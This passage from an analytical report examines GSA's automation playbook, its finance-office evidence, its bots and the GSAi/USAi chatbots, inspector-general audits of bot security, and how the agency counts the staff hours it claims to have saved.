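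GSA tries to prevent careless cuts. Whoever proposes eliminating a task presents the case at a meeting of at most two hours, where the others raise objections. The proposer then researches those objections, and the group decides at a second meeting. GSA also warns against "a misguided elimination-first mindset", so teams should consider elimination first but not assume it is the right choice.

If the team decides to automate, it chooses a tool based on how orderly the data is and whether the task calls for human judgment. It then writes a short project charter that lists the scores, the expected savings and the resources needed.

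### An example: the contractor check

Before awarding a contract, a federal contracting officer has to determine that the company is "responsible", which roughly means reliable and honest enough to do the work. GSA's main example of an EOA project is a bot for this check.

To do the check by hand, the officer searches two databases for every company that made an offer: SAM.gov, where companies register to do business with the government and agencies list those they have barred, and FAPIIS.gov, which holds records on contractors' integrity and past performance. The officer then summarizes the results and files the summary. The searching and summarizing are the same each time and require little judgment, so a bot can do them, while the officer still decides whether the company is responsible.

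In the charter, the project gets a 7 for both impact and feasibility. The agency already has the technology, but getting the bot access to GSA's systems could be difficult. GSA projects that the bot would save 4,000 hours a year, which it calculated by multiplying the number of people who do the check by the weekly hours each spends on it and by 52. Building the bot would take an estimated 160 hours, 120 for a developer and 40 for a business analyst. If both estimates are right, the bot would save that many hours in about two weeks. The 160 hours seem low, however, because they leave out the time of the officers who explain and test the process, the security reviewers, and anyone who later has to repair the bot.

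Once the agency approves the charter, the project enters the third phase, which covers building and maintenance and has no fixed end. The team first spends 60 days recording how officers currently do the check, finding out which systems the bot can access, and writing a design document. Developers then have 30 days to build and launch the bot. Before the launch, security and privacy staff review it, and the contracting officers who will use it must test it and approve the results.

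After the launch, the developers watch the bot closely in normal use and fix what goes wrong, a period called "hypercare". Even a simple task needs this monitoring. If one of the websites changed its layout, a badly designed bot could miss the record of a company's past trouble and report that there was none. An officer who no longer searches by hand might not notice the error.

GSA also plans how to prepare the officers for the change, using announcements, written procedures, live training, and surveys before and after. The program should then ask them regularly, for example once a year, whether the bot still does what they need.

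The schedule is longer than it first appears because the second phase already includes mapping the process, and the team in the example maps it again during the 60-day assessment. An agency that followed the playbook literally would need about 25 weeks to get from its first meeting to a working bot.

All of this is a template for other agencies to copy, so it doesn't show how long a real project took. GSA numbers the project A-24-9 on one page and A-21-9 on another, and the people in charge have what appear to be placeholder names (Mary, John and Janet Smith). The example is also out of date, because the bot searches by DUNS number, an identifier that the government stopped using in April 2022.

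GSA did finish a contractor responsibility bot in early 2020 and intended to try it with other agencies later that year, according to the *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* plan. GSA published no results for the bot in that plan or in the playbook, so the 4,000 hours remain a projection in a sample form.

### What happened in the finance office

GSA's main evidence for the method is its finance office, where it reports these changes:

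| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (FTEs) | 450 | 343 |
| Funds certified on time | 87.7% | 95.9% |
| Aged invoices | 2.58% | Under 1% |
| Employee survey score | 66% | 88% |

Certifying funds means confirming that money is available before the agency commits to spending it. GSA dates the staff reduction to 2018–2020 but gives no dates for the other measures. It also reports that the office eliminated all "material weaknesses" and "significant deficiencies", the auditors' terms for serious problems in financial controls.

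By these figures, a quarter fewer people did the work more promptly and were happier in their jobs. This before-and-after comparison is useful evidence that an office can go through a large staff cut without its main measures getting worse, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement. To find that out, GSA would have needed a similar group that didn't use EOA. The finance office had four regional zones that followed the same procedures, so GSA could have introduced EOA in two of them and compared them with the other two. GSA reports no such test.

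We can at least see what was happening before EOA from the several years of figures in GSA's 2019 case study, and they weaken the case considerably.

The survey score of 66% matches the office's employee engagement score for FY2015, about three years before EOA began. Engagement had already reached 80% by FY2018, so EOA can't explain the first 14 points of the 22-point rise to 88%. The score rose by nearly five points a year up to FY2018 and, if the 88% dates from 2020, by about four points a year after that.

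EOA can also explain only part of the improvement in audit results. The office had two material weaknesses in FY2014 and none in any of the next four years. Significant deficiencies fell from 36 to two over the same period. EOA could have affected the results in the last two of those years at most.

GSA also counts 45 projects to standardize and improve processes among the office's EOA actions, but the office had completed them before EOA started. In the case study, it credited these earlier projects with an "almost immediate improvement" in how promptly it certified funds and paid invoices. The office had also moved most routine transactions, including invoicing and bill paying, to the Department of Agriculture, so the drop in aged invoices may be partly due to Agriculture's staff.

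A defender of EOA could fairly reply that standardizing processes is what "optimize" means, and that it hardly matters when the office adopted the name. The finance office is therefore a reasonable example of what a thorough reorganization can do, but a much weaker example of automation. GSA had no bots until the 100-day push that led to EOA, so any earlier improvements happened without them.

The staff numbers are also hard to interpret. The office's workforce fell from 905 in FY2015 to 535 by the time of the 2019 case study. Outsourcing to the Department of Agriculture shifted the work of nearly 250 employees and contractors, which may account for as much as two-thirds of the fall. The office also used early retirement, buyouts and a hiring freeze. That freeze had lasted nearly two years by August 2018, but GSA's playbook describes a two-year freeze from 2018 to 2020. Either the freeze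 lasted about four years, there were two freezes, or the playbook's dates are wrong. It is also unclear why the playbook starts from 450 people when the case study gives 535, although the two may count different groups.

Andy Stegmaier of the consulting firm Management Science & Innovation, who co-wrote the playbook, was on the finance office's transformation team. He knows the work firsthand but has an interest in presenting it as a success.

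### Redesign and cuts in a different order

The finance office lost staff under much easier conditions than GSA as a whole did in 2025. It began in FY2015 with a 60-day assessment of its services, structure and staff. It then found another agency to take over routine transactions, reorganized, and standardized its processes, while the hiring freeze and buyouts gradually reduced the workforce. By the playbook's figures, the office lost 107 jobs over 24 months, or four to five a month. In 2025, the same office lost about 30% of its staff to deferred resignation, with little time for handovers.

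The finance office also measured its workload before deciding where it needed people. About 120 of its employees processed orders from agencies that prepay GSA for repairs and alterations to their offices. In one region, each employee handled 289 orders a year, and in another only 43. Local experts pointed out that some orders were far larger than others, so the office counted transactions instead and still found a range from 869 to 2,025 per employee. It made the median region's productivity the standard and moved staff accordingly. Afterward, the range across zones was roughly 1,250 to 1,500 transactions per employee.

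The whole analysis took one person less than 40 hours. PBS, the finance office's customer for this work, did no comparable planning before its own cuts in 2025, although three of its regional commissioners had helped design the finance office's new structure. PBS also suspended its main tenant survey during its reorganization, whereas the finance office had surveyed its customers every quarter during its own.

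The order matters partly because EOA depends on people who know the work. GSA calls for them at nearly every step, from mapping the process to testing the bot, and its list of common pitfalls includes knowledge held by only a few people and missing experts. When the only person who understands a process resigns, the colleagues who take it over have to learn it before they can simplify it. If they don't know why a step exists, they can't safely drop it.

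Making cuts first may motivate employees to improve their processes. GSA writes that the finance office's hiring freeze gave them "an added incentive" to do so, which is plausible, since people doing two jobs rarely defend unnecessary tasks. But they also have less time for mapping sessions. The method also relies on employees to report how much of their own work is unnecessary, which takes some trust. Badorrek could tell them in 2019 that their jobs were safe, but after the layoff notices of 2025, an employee might reasonably hesitate to tell management that a third of the job could be eliminated.

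There are good reasons for redesigning first, and what happened at PBS in 2025 is consistent with them, but one office's experience is not enough to prove that it works better. GSA has since had to add hiring as a further step. Robles reported that by November 2026 it was trying to recruit 1,000 people for its purchasing service, with an emphasis on entry-level jobs.

### Education, NASA and other agencies

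In its June announcement, GSA said that the playbook also draws on "operational deployments" at the Department of Education and NASA during the first Trump administration. Results from these pilots would help show whether EOA works outside the agency that invented it, but GSA includes none in the playbook and doesn't describe what the pilots changed. The clearest evidence of them there is a sample staff survey, which GSA says "several pilot agencies" used.

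Government records from the time add little. In July 2020, the goal's leaders planned for one unnamed agency to begin a pilot by the end of September, with others to follow in early 2021. The last progress update on the goal, *January 2021 Updates Show Progress on Cross-Agency Priority and Agency Priority Goals* (2021), reports that bot use grew nearly 200% at 23 agencies but doesn't mention EOA pilots. The Trump administration left office two weeks later, so any pilot that started on schedule had only a few months under the leaders who launched it.

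NASA was experimenting with bots in 2018, when it began using them to find and deal with problem grants that staff had previously searched for by hand. That project came before GSA's plan to take EOA to other agencies, so it probably wasn't part of the pilot.

GSA had planned to write the playbook in the last three months of 2020 but published it more than five years later. Many of its lessons therefore predate the AI chatbots that GSA now promotes, although its advice to simplify a process before automating it also applies to chatbots.

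The playbook's potential audience had grown in the meantime. According to MeriTalk, 434,329 people had left federal jobs between January 20, 2025, and June 2026, a figure that doesn't subtract new hires. Many agencies that use the playbook will, like GSA, have already cut staff.

It is unknown how many agencies have started using the playbook. GSA began promoting it before publication, at a May 12 technology showcase that more than 2,000 people attended online, according to Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies*. Lynch hoped to hold a larger, governmentwide event in July. That month, *GSA to take its Emerging Tech Showcase governmentwide* (Konkel, 2026) reported that GSA was inviting federal employees from every agency to the next showcase.

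Attendance is weak evidence that agencies use the playbook. GSA reported in June that it had signed agreements with 24 agencies for USAi, its AI platform, and was working on 40 more, but it has published no such figures for the playbook. By early December 2026, no other agency had publicly reported results from using it. Some may be using it quietly, since it is free and they don't need GSA's permission. The playbook also lost its most prominent advocate when Lynch left, less than four months after it came out.

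## Which tools do the automating, and who checks them?

GSA automates office work mainly with bots and AI tools. The bots follow fixed rules and have done narrow jobs such as filling in forms since 2018. The AI tools are built on language models, which can handle ordinary writing but sometimes make mistakes. In March 2026, most of the AI tools GSA had designed for particular staff tasks were not yet running. GSA has rules for checking both kinds of software, but its inspector general found that the agency skipped several of its security checks on bots and then removed those checks from its policy.

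### How a bot differs from a chatbot

A robotic process automation (RPA) bot uses the same screens as an employee. It signs in to a system, copies a number, pastes it into a form and sends an email. A developer has to write down every step in advance, including what the bot should do when a field is empty. Some bots are "attended", meaning an employee starts them or supplies information along the way. Others run on a schedule.

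A chatbot such as GSAi uses a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce a likely response to whatever the user types. Nobody has to write rules for each task. An employee can paste in a 40-page contract and ask for the payment terms, and the chatbot will answer even if the contract has an unusual layout. But it may miss a clause or make one up, and the employee can't tell from the wording that the answer is wrong.

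A bot does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so GSA can test it on sample cases before launch and again whenever a connected system changes. If its rules contain a mistake, though, the bot will repeat it in every record it handles. A chatbot's mistakes are scattered and hard to predict. Testing can show roughly how often they happen, but someone still has to check each answer that matters.

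The decision chart in GSA's playbook starts with whether a process needs "situational human judgment". If it doesn't, the next question is whether the data is structured, meaning it always comes in the same format, as in a database. If it is, an ordinary bot is suitable. If the data comes as scanned letters or long documents, the agency needs software that can read them. GSA also tells teams to consider how often the task comes up, how many systems it involves and who owns them. Its sample staff survey includes a simpler test of whether an employee could easily give a new colleague a set of instructions for the job.

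### What the bots do

GSA says it deployed more than 190 automations between 2019 and 2025, across every part of the agency. One of the best known is HACMAN, which employees in the purchasing service use to process orders from other agencies. It finds the lowest-priced goods and services, and an employee then buys them. GSA's archived blog post *Have you heard a-BOT it?* describes this as taking minutes instead of hours, but its totals come to only about 15 minutes saved per order.

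A bot that looks for the lowest price depends on accurate product listings. In August 2026, MeriTalk reported an inspector general's finding that inaccurate product data had limited GSA's automated price comparisons, so agencies might overpay. It is unclear whether HACMAN uses the same data. If it does, it could pick the wrong product.

Another bot helps contractors' employees get the cards that let them into federal buildings. GSA staff must complete a form for each employee, and an audit had found many errors in the data they typed by hand. According to GSA's *CIW Form Filler*, the bot runs every 10 minutes during working hours, takes the contract details from GSA's contract-writing system and fills in five sections of the form. It then emails the responsible official and flags anything that needs review. A bot should make fewer copying mistakes than a tired person, provided that the contract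 record is correct.

Bots can also pass work to each other. NORA, a reminder bot, looks for contracts that ended at least 45 days ago and seem financially ready to close. It emails the contracting officer a summary with a link to request help from CLARA, which can review the contract's finances and close it. The officer decides whether to send the request.

GSA had started using automation that went beyond fixed rules before it had a chatbot. A new accounting standard required it to find particular terms in more than 8,000 leases by October 2023. The leases ran to over 600,000 pages in many formats, and some were poor scans, so an ordinary bot couldn't have done the job. GSA used software that turns images into text and then searches the text for the terms.

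### From GSAi to USAi

GSA introduced GSAi in March 2025, during the staff cuts. By July, employees were using it to write descriptions of properties for sale, review contracts and learn to code, according to FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*. Stephen Ehikian, then acting administrator, said staff were also building small internal tools with it.

In August 2025, GSA launched USAi, which gave other agencies the same kind of chatbot for free. USAi also lets an agency connect language models to its own software and compare models by running the same tests on each. Managers can see how much their staff use it and what that costs.

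GSA's documents don't always distinguish between the two names. In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, Zachary Whitman (2025), the agency's chief AI officer, describes GSA's own employees as using "the USAi general chatbot". His position gives that wording some weight, so reports that GSA would use USAi to automate the million hours may be less odd than they seem.

GSAi included models from Anthropic and Meta in July 2025, and Whitman's plan lists OpenAI and Google among USAi's providers. Ehikian said that GSA swapped models as new ones came out, so a list from 2025 is a poor guide to what employees can use in December 2026. He called the agency "Switzerland" because it didn't want to favor any company.

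In June 2026, Lynch said that USAi hosted more than 25 agencies and would add another 16 by the end of the year, Nextgov reported. This is the latest count available, and it includes any agency with access, whether a few people are trying USAi out or a whole department uses it every day.

USAi was free for federal agencies, but they now pay a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", according to FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported the coming change in April. In May, Whitman said GSA was still working out with agencies what to charge, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*. GSA planned to start charging in FY2027, but its website listed a charge in early September, a month before that fiscal year began. GSA gave neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk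 details about the prices.

The timing may hurt USAi, because agencies can buy AI directly through GSA's other deals. On September 10, GSA announced a 50% discount on ChatGPT for 27 months from October 1, with no platform fee or minimum spending, according to MeriTalk. In October, GSA also expanded its deal for Anthropic's Claude. Agencies that have already chosen a model have much less reason to pay for USAi than those that still want to compare models.

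### How many employees use AI

GSA's leaders have given three figures for AI use among their own staff:

| Period | Share of GSA staff | Who said it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 15% used AI regularly | Lynch, June 2026 |
| July 2025 | 50% used GSAi every day, on average | Ehikian, July 2025 |
| June 2026 | About 70% used AI regularly | Lynch, June 2026 |

Use has almost certainly grown since early 2025, when GSAi didn't exist yet, but the figures are hard to compare. Ehikian's figure is for daily use of one chatbot, while Lynch's are for regular use of AI in general, which could include the Gemini features in employees' email and documents. "Regularly" might mean daily or monthly. FedScoop noted that it was unclear how GSA arrived at the 50%, and Nextgov's account of Lynch's remarks doesn't include a method either. GSA could publish better numbers, since USAi records how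 much people use it.

GSA's staff was also shrinking. Half of the payroll in late June 2025 was about 6,400 people, or roughly 5,400 excluding those who had accepted deferred resignation by May. In January 2026, 70% of the staff was about 5,900 people. So the number of people using AI may have hardly changed between the two claims, even though their share of the staff rose by 20 points. The share could have risen partly because people who didn't use AI were more likely to leave.

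None of these figures measures what the employees got done. When an interviewer asked Ehikian whether GSA tracked the efficiencies from AI, he gave the bot program as his example.

### AI tools in use and in development

Federal agencies have to publish a list of their AI uses. GSA's 2025 inventory, last updated on March 12, 2026, lists 49. Of these, 17 were in operation, three were in trials, and 29 were still being developed or acquired.

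GSA classes six of the 17 working systems as generative AI. Three of them are general-purpose: GSAi, USAi and Gemini for Google Workspace. Two others help managers track progress on GSA's strategy and decide what to do with its buildings. Only the sixth, the Leasing Desk Guide Bot, helps with a specific staff job. It answers questions using GSA's leasing manual, which should be useful in an office that has lost many of its leasing specialists, but it can't negotiate leases.

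All three trials also appear to use language models. One tests an assistant for users of GSA's product catalog, another tests a chatbot for questions about pricing policy, and the third tests a tool that extracts information from technology purchasing documents.

The tools with the clearest promise of saving staff time were all still in development:

| Planned tool | Task | What GSA hopes for |
|---|---|---|
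| ASSIST Auto Copy and Summarize | Entering contract data into a purchasing system | 80% less time per contract, from 45–60 minutes now |
| ASSIST Global Search | Finding records in the same system | 30 seconds per search instead of up to five minutes |
| SINSpector | Checking for banned or misplaced products on GSA's shopping site | Faster and more consistent reviews |
| Software Supply Chain Security Research | Looking into security flaws in outside software | Progress on a backlog of more than 200 issues |
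| Test-fit layouts | Drawing a first office layout for a tenant | One to three days instead of weeks or months |

GSA wants at least some of these tools to do work that it no longer has enough people for after the cuts. It gives "staffing reductions" as one reason for SINSpector and "personnel losses" as a reason for another tool, which would write descriptions of surplus property from photos.

A month after this update, Lynch said that GSA had identified about 400,000 hours. Few of those hours can have come from AI tools for specific tasks, because few such tools were running. Most must have come from bots, general use of chatbots, work that GSA dropped or simplified, or savings that it still only expected.

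GSA may have launched some of the 29 since March. In May it created an office for automation and AI in its purchasing service. In October GSA Labs, the volunteer program, reported finding $229 million in potential savings and revenue, but most of that would come from a proposed new fee structure, according to MeriTalk.

GSA lists only one of the 49 uses as "agentic", meaning the AI can carry out a series of steps by itself. This tool would answer routine questions about orders and open a case when a delivery was wrong. Another project in development would connect GSA's bots to AI that can read invoices, forms and emails. Those bots could do far more, but they would no longer be fully predictable, so testing them once before launch would not be enough.

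### The federal rules and GSA's plan

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memo M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and memo M-25-22 on how they buy it. The strictest requirements are for "high-impact" AI, which roughly means systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

GSA's compliance plan, which Whitman prepared in September 2025, requires the owner of a high-impact system to write an impact statement and a plan to test the system under real conditions. The chief AI officer, or someone that officer names, must then independently evaluate the system before the agency can use it. Once the system is running, GSA must monitor it, have people review its decisions regularly, train its users and tell the public about it. The chief AI officer can waive some requirements, but GSA had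 issued no waivers when it published the plan.

The clearest high-impact example at GSA is the face matching in Login.gov, the service people use to sign in to government websites. If the software wrongly rejects someone's photo, that person could lose access to benefits.

Little of the million-hour effort is likely to meet that definition. A chatbot that drafts an email or looks up a leasing rule doesn't decide anybody's rights. For such tools, a committee with members from across GSA decides whether to approve each proposed use, and the agency has to register each system again every year. But the committee doesn't check individual answers, so if GSAi gives a contracting officer a wrong summary, the officer is the only person likely to notice.

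These rules don't apply to ordinary bots, because OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. GSA's inventory lists none of the agency's rule-based bots, but GSA's IT security policies do cover them.

The committee answers to a board of senior officials, which decides how much risk GSA will accept from AI. The deputy administrator chairs the board, and Whitman is co-chair. Lynch, who was deputy administrator until he left in September 2026, therefore led the automation drive while chairing the body that was supposed to restrain it. Combining the two roles helps the board get things done, since its chair can make offices cooperate, but it makes an independent view harder to get. The heads of security and privacy and the general counsel also have seats, so others could object. It is unclear who chairs the board now.

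GSA's monitoring was also unfinished. In the plan, Whitman wrote that the agency was still evaluating tools to monitor generative AI continuously and developing a strategy to track how its AI systems behave. By then, half of its staff were supposedly using GSAi every day.

Since October 2026, GSA has also had new requirements for companies that sell language models to the government. According to MeriTalk, they cover human oversight, data handling and incident reporting, among other things. The requirements may make suppliers more careful, but they don't provide GSA with staff to read the models' output.

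### What the inspector general found about the bots

The most detailed evidence about GSA's checks comes from an inspector general's audit that began in October 2022, before the staff cuts and GSAi. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (GSA OIG, 2024) covers a program with 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. GSA IT builds bots for part of its own organization, and the finance office builds them for everyone else.

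Security matters because bots are fast and have access to a lot of data. A bot could spoil thousands of records, while an employee who misunderstands an instruction might spoil only a few before a colleague notices.

GSA's policy required three kinds of monitoring, and the auditors found that GSA did none of them:

- The program was supposed to detect bots that read or moved more data than they should. It never developed a way to do so.
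- The employees who run the bots were supposed to review activity logs every week. They never had access to the logs.
- The program was supposed to review each bot's security every year. It didn't complete these reviews.

Staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new policy without any of the three.

An earlier interview makes the problem with the logs look worse. In GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA's RPA Success Story Provides a Template for Widespread Agency Adoption*, James Gregory, then the program's manager, praised a bot that processes purchase-card transactions because it records every transaction for auditors. Good records are a real advantage of bots over people, but they only help catch errors if somebody looks at them.

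The auditors also checked the security plans of 16 systems that bots used. None described the bots' access in the way GSA's policy required, and seven didn't mention bots. When GSA learned of this, it changed the requirement to a suggestion.

GSA also let people keep access to bots it had retired. Under its policy, as the auditors read it, people who had run a retired bot should have lost their access within 14 days, but for 55 of 56 such assignments they didn't. Seven people kept access to one bot that handled personal data, including Social Security numbers, for almost 10 months after its retirement. The developers of the retired bots never lost their access. The program's director said nobody had thought about how to retire bots when GSA set the program up.

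GSA agreed with all seven of the resulting recommendations but disputed parts of the finding:

- On the risk of mass errors, it replied that its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The auditors answered that they had taken the risk from a guide by a federal group that GSA itself had founded.
- On the monitoring it had dropped, GSA replied that the new policy kept bots secure. The auditors repeated that GSA had removed requirements as they pointed out violations.
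- On the security plans, GSA said it would make the requirement mandatory again.
- On access, GSA argued that its policy only required someone to notify the account managers within 14 days, and that it disabled the bots themselves promptly. It accepted that it needed to improve.

GSA had good reason to change its monitoring rule, which required weekly reviews by people who couldn't see the logs. The auditors also reported no case in which a bot had leaked or damaged data. But GSA could have given the reviewers access to the logs. It made the changes piecemeal, under pressure from an audit, without first assessing which checks it needed.

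GSA OIG still lists four of the seven recommendations as open. Those four are for GSA to assess its bot policy as a whole, enforce it, and review the security plans of every system its bots use. These are large jobs, and GSA had asked for more time because key people had left. The three that are no longer open were mostly for new procedures, including one for removing access to retired bots.

GSA has responded better to an earlier audit. In November 2023, GSA OIG found that the agency had no good evidence that its bots saved as much time as it claimed. GSA hadn't checked the savings with the people who used the bots or tracked what the bots cost. The auditors recommended that it do both, and GSA acknowledged the recommendations without disputing them. In June 2026, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action and needed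 to do nothing more. That is good news for the Million Hour Challenge, but the reviewers did only limited testing of the new procedures and didn't audit the hours GSA has claimed since.

The inspector general's office has published no comparable audit of GSAi or USAi. Its technology chief, surnamed English, argued in July 2026 that AI changes too quickly for one-time security reviews, according to MeriTalk. This is a particular problem for a platform that keeps swapping models. A prompt that worked well with last year's model may give different results with its replacement, and a yearly registration could easily miss the change.

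### What checking requires of a smaller staff

GSA's planned tool for contract data might leave employees little time for review. Entering the data by hand takes 45 minutes to an hour, and GSA wants to cut that by 80%. Even if the AI did its part instantly, an employee would have nine to 12 minutes per contract to compare the result with the original documents and fix any errors. That may be enough time to check a list of names and amounts, but probably not a summary, because the only sure way to find out what a summary left out is to read the whole document.

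Some tasks are much harder to check than others. If a chatbot writes a short program, the employee can run it to see whether it works. If it quotes a rule from the leasing manual and gives the page, the employee can look it up in a minute. Reviewing a draft of contract requirements is harder because the reviewer has to know what a good contract should require. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so careless review does less damage, but people can also become less inclined to review carefully.

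GSA is short of people who could do the harder reviews. One of its planned AI tools would coach employees in writing contract requirements because few experts are available to do it. GSA plans to test the tool by comparing it with experienced human coaches, which requires time from the same few experts. The purchasing service's hiring drive won't fix the shortage soon because it emphasizes entry-level jobs. New recruits may adopt the AI tools quickly, but they will have trouble spotting a plausible mistake in a kind of contract they have never handled.

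Someone has to run each bot, repair it when a website changes and remove the access of colleagues who leave. GSA was already bad at removing access in 2022, before the mass departures of 2025 and the deep cuts to GSA IT, which secures the systems the bots use.

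## How is a saved hour counted, and how many have been saved?

Before starting a project, GSA usually estimates how many hours it will save, based on how long employees currently spend on the work. By June 2026, GSA had claimed about 900,000 hours toward its goal of one million. It is unclear how much of that time employees had gained by then, and no published data show what they did with it.

### The formula

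In its playbook, GSA estimates a project's yearly savings with a simple formula:

*number of people who do the task × average hours each spends on it per week × 52*

GSA estimates that the contractor-check bot, which would look up companies' records before a contract award, would save 4,000 hours a year, or about 77 hours a week across the agency. GSA doesn't say how many contracting officers do the check or how long each spends on it. The estimate could mean 77 officers who each spend an hour a week, or 154 who each spend half an hour. In the second case, an error of ten minutes in the weekly average, which is easy to make when guessing how long a routine task takes, would put the yearly total off by more than 1,300 hours.

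Multiplying by 52 may also inflate the total. A federal employee with 20 days of annual leave and 11 public holidays works about 46 weeks a year. If the officers report what they do in a normal working week, the total should be about 3,540 hours.

The staff cuts also make GSA likely to overcount hours by multiplying the new average time per officer by the old headcount. Suppose that 154 officers each spent half an hour a week on the check and a third of them then left. The others would have to spend about 45 minutes each, and the total would stay at about 4,000 hours a year. Multiplying 45 minutes a week by the original 154 officers would give about 6,000.

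A bigger problem is that the formula counts the time employees spend on the whole task, while a bot may do only part of it. In the playbook's sample announcement, GSA tells contracting officers that the bot will eliminate "some of their manual work" and leave more time for evaluating companies. If the 4,000 hours include that evaluation, the bot can't save all of them.

The table below shows how the estimate changes under less favorable assumptions. At an assumed 30 minutes per manual check, 4,000 hours covers 8,000 checks a year. The 30 minutes, 60% and five minutes are illustrations, not GSA's figures.

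| Assumption | Hours saved per year |
|---|---|
| The bot does the whole task | 4,000 |
| The bot does the whole task, but an officer spends five minutes checking each result | 3,333 |
| The bot does 60% of the task | 2,400 |
| The bot does 60% of the task, and an officer spends five minutes checking each result | 1,733 |

The bot looks worth building even under the worst assumption considered, since GSA would take about five weeks to recover the 160 hours it expects to spend on it. But the bot would save no time if it did 60% of the task and checking took 18 minutes.

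The discounts matter more when GSA adds up many such estimates. If every project fell as far short of its estimate as in the last row of the table, GSA could report a million hours saved when its employees had gained only about 430,000.

GSA's formula also doesn't subtract the hours of work a project requires. The six sample projects in the playbook would save 12,400 hours a year altogether and seem to require only 156 hours of work. One of them, which would gather performance data automatically, gets the lowest possible score for feasibility, yet GSA lists just 16 hours of work for it. A project that difficult should take longer, though GSA may have filled in the sample entries without much thought.

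GSA uses a better method elsewhere in the playbook. In an example about time-off requests, it multiplies the minutes each step takes by the number of times the step happens in a month. That comes to about 670 hours a year. The inputs come from system logs, an email audit and a timed trial, so someone else could check them. GSA could repeat the measurement after changing the process to see how much time it had saved.

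### Two bots' savings, worked backward

GSA's claims for individual bots are easier to check than its totals, because some of them include the number of transactions.

HACMAN, a bot that finds the lowest prices for orders, had handled nearly 20,000 orders and saved almost 5,000 hours, according to GSA's archived blog post about its bots. That is about 15 minutes per order, which seems believable for a price search. At one hour per order, the total would be nearly 20,000 hours.

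GSA credits its form-filling bot with saving 13,000 hours a year, counting 30 minutes for each form that a contractor's employee needs to get a building access card. This implies 26,000 forms a year, or roughly 100 every working day. GSA could confirm this number by counting the forms the bot has completed.

The estimate of 30 minutes saved per form is harder to confirm, because an official still has to deal with anything the bot flags. If the bot actually saves 20 minutes per form, the yearly total falls from 13,000 hours to about 8,700. The total also depends on how many contractors GSA hires. If the agency cancels contracts and needs a fifth fewer forms, the bot saves a fifth less time, but an estimate made before the launch would stay at 13,000 hours unless somebody updated it.

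### Identified, projected, realized and redeployed hours

An official who talks about "saved" hours could mean any of four things:

- Hours are identified when somebody has found work that GSA might drop, simplify or automate.
- They are projected when GSA has estimated what a particular change would save. The 4,000 hours for the contractor check are an example.
- They are realized when the change is in place and employees have stopped spending the time.
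- They are redeployed when employees use the time for something more valuable.

GSA makes similar distinctions in its method. *The Blueprint Beneath the Bots* (Coghill, 2026), a commentary for an institute that teaches enterprise architecture, lists "capacity identified", "capacity created" and "realization rate" among the playbook's measures. The realization rate is presumably the share of identified hours that an agency actually frees. It would be the most useful number GSA could publish about the Million Hour Challenge, but no rate for the challenge was public by early December 2026.

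GSA defines the challenge as *shifting* a million hours from low-value to high-value work, so strictly only redeployed hours should count. But one of the playbook's example goals is "annualized capacity created or redeployed", and the "or" lets an agency count an hour without finding out how the employee used it.

Redeployment is hardest when a saving is divided among many employees. GSA's bot program aimed to save 2,000 hours per bot, about one person's working year. Its manager at the time, James Gregory, told GovCIO Media & Research that the goal was meant to free one employee for more complex work, but admitted that it was "not always one-to-one". If a bot takes over one person's whole job, that person can move to another. If it saves 154 contracting officers half an hour a week each, the total is larger, but no officer gains enough time to take over a neglected lease.

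Better service would be good evidence that employees were using the time well. GSA advises agencies to judge their projects partly by faster processing, smaller backlogs and happier customers. Coghill also recommends looking at results such as clean audits instead of the hours that bots log. Neither approach would prove that automation caused an improvement, but an agency that had redeployed hundreds of thousands of hours should be able to show some shorter queues.

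### The totals GSA has published

GSA officials have published or announced these totals since the middle of 2025:

| Date | Work covered | Hours | What the claim supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automation in the first half of 2025 | Over 300,000 | Realized, by GSA's account |
| April 2026 | Million Hour Challenge | About 400,000 | Identified |
| June 2026 | Automation, 2019–2025 | Over 2 million | Realized, by GSA's estimate |
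| June 2026 | Work eliminated, FY2019–2025 | Over 115,000 a year | Projected |
| June 2026 | Work optimized, FY2019–2025 | Over 125,000 a year | Projected |
| June 2026 | Million Hour Challenge: automation | About 400,000 | Realized, by Lynch's account |
| June 2026 | Million Hour Challenge: employees' suggestions | 500,000 | Identified, perhaps projected |
| October 2026 | All EOA projects since 2018 | 2.1 million | Realized, by GSA's estimate |

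None of these claims supports redeployment. The October date is when GSA last updated the web page, and the page's figure may be older.

#### The years before the challenge

In a note in its playbook, GSA describes its figures for eliminated and optimized hours as "unaudited", calculated "before project deployment", and used to decide which projects to do first. It also describes them as estimates of the hours the manual process takes each year. If that is literally true, GSA counted all the time employees spent on each process. This makes sense for work that GSA dropped, but it overstates the saving for work that GSA only simplified, since employees still have to do what is left.

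The note doesn't apply to the two million hours from automation. GSA calls that figure an estimate too, but doesn't explain in the playbook how it calculated the number. It is also unclear whether GSA corrected its older numbers after the inspector general's 2023 audit of bot savings.

The two million hours are consistent with GSA's other claims. Over seven years, they average about 286,000 a year. When the program had 75 automations, Gregory said that each was adding about 3,400 hours of work capacity, above the goal of 2,000. If those are hours per year, the 75 automations together added about 255,000 a year. But these are all GSA's own estimates, and they could all be too high for the same reason.

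The figure of 300,000 hours for early 2025 came from Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting head. In Government Executive's *GSA plans to optimize operations following cost-cutting, agency head says*, he credited a process for automating "a lot of back office operations". Bots that GSA had built over the years could account for most or all of that total, so it need not reflect a sudden gain under new leadership. GSA had deployed about 190 automations by the end of 2025. At Gregory's average, they would save about 320,000 hours in six months if all were running, or about 270,000 if GSA had retired the same share as in the inspector general's audit.

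#### From 400,000 to 900,000 hours

Lynch's account of the challenge's progress changed quickly in the spring of 2026. On April 14, Washington Technology quoted his figure of about 400,000 hours "currently identified". In early June, it reported that GSA was more than halfway to a million. Later that month, Lynch gave the two figures in the table that add up to 900,000.

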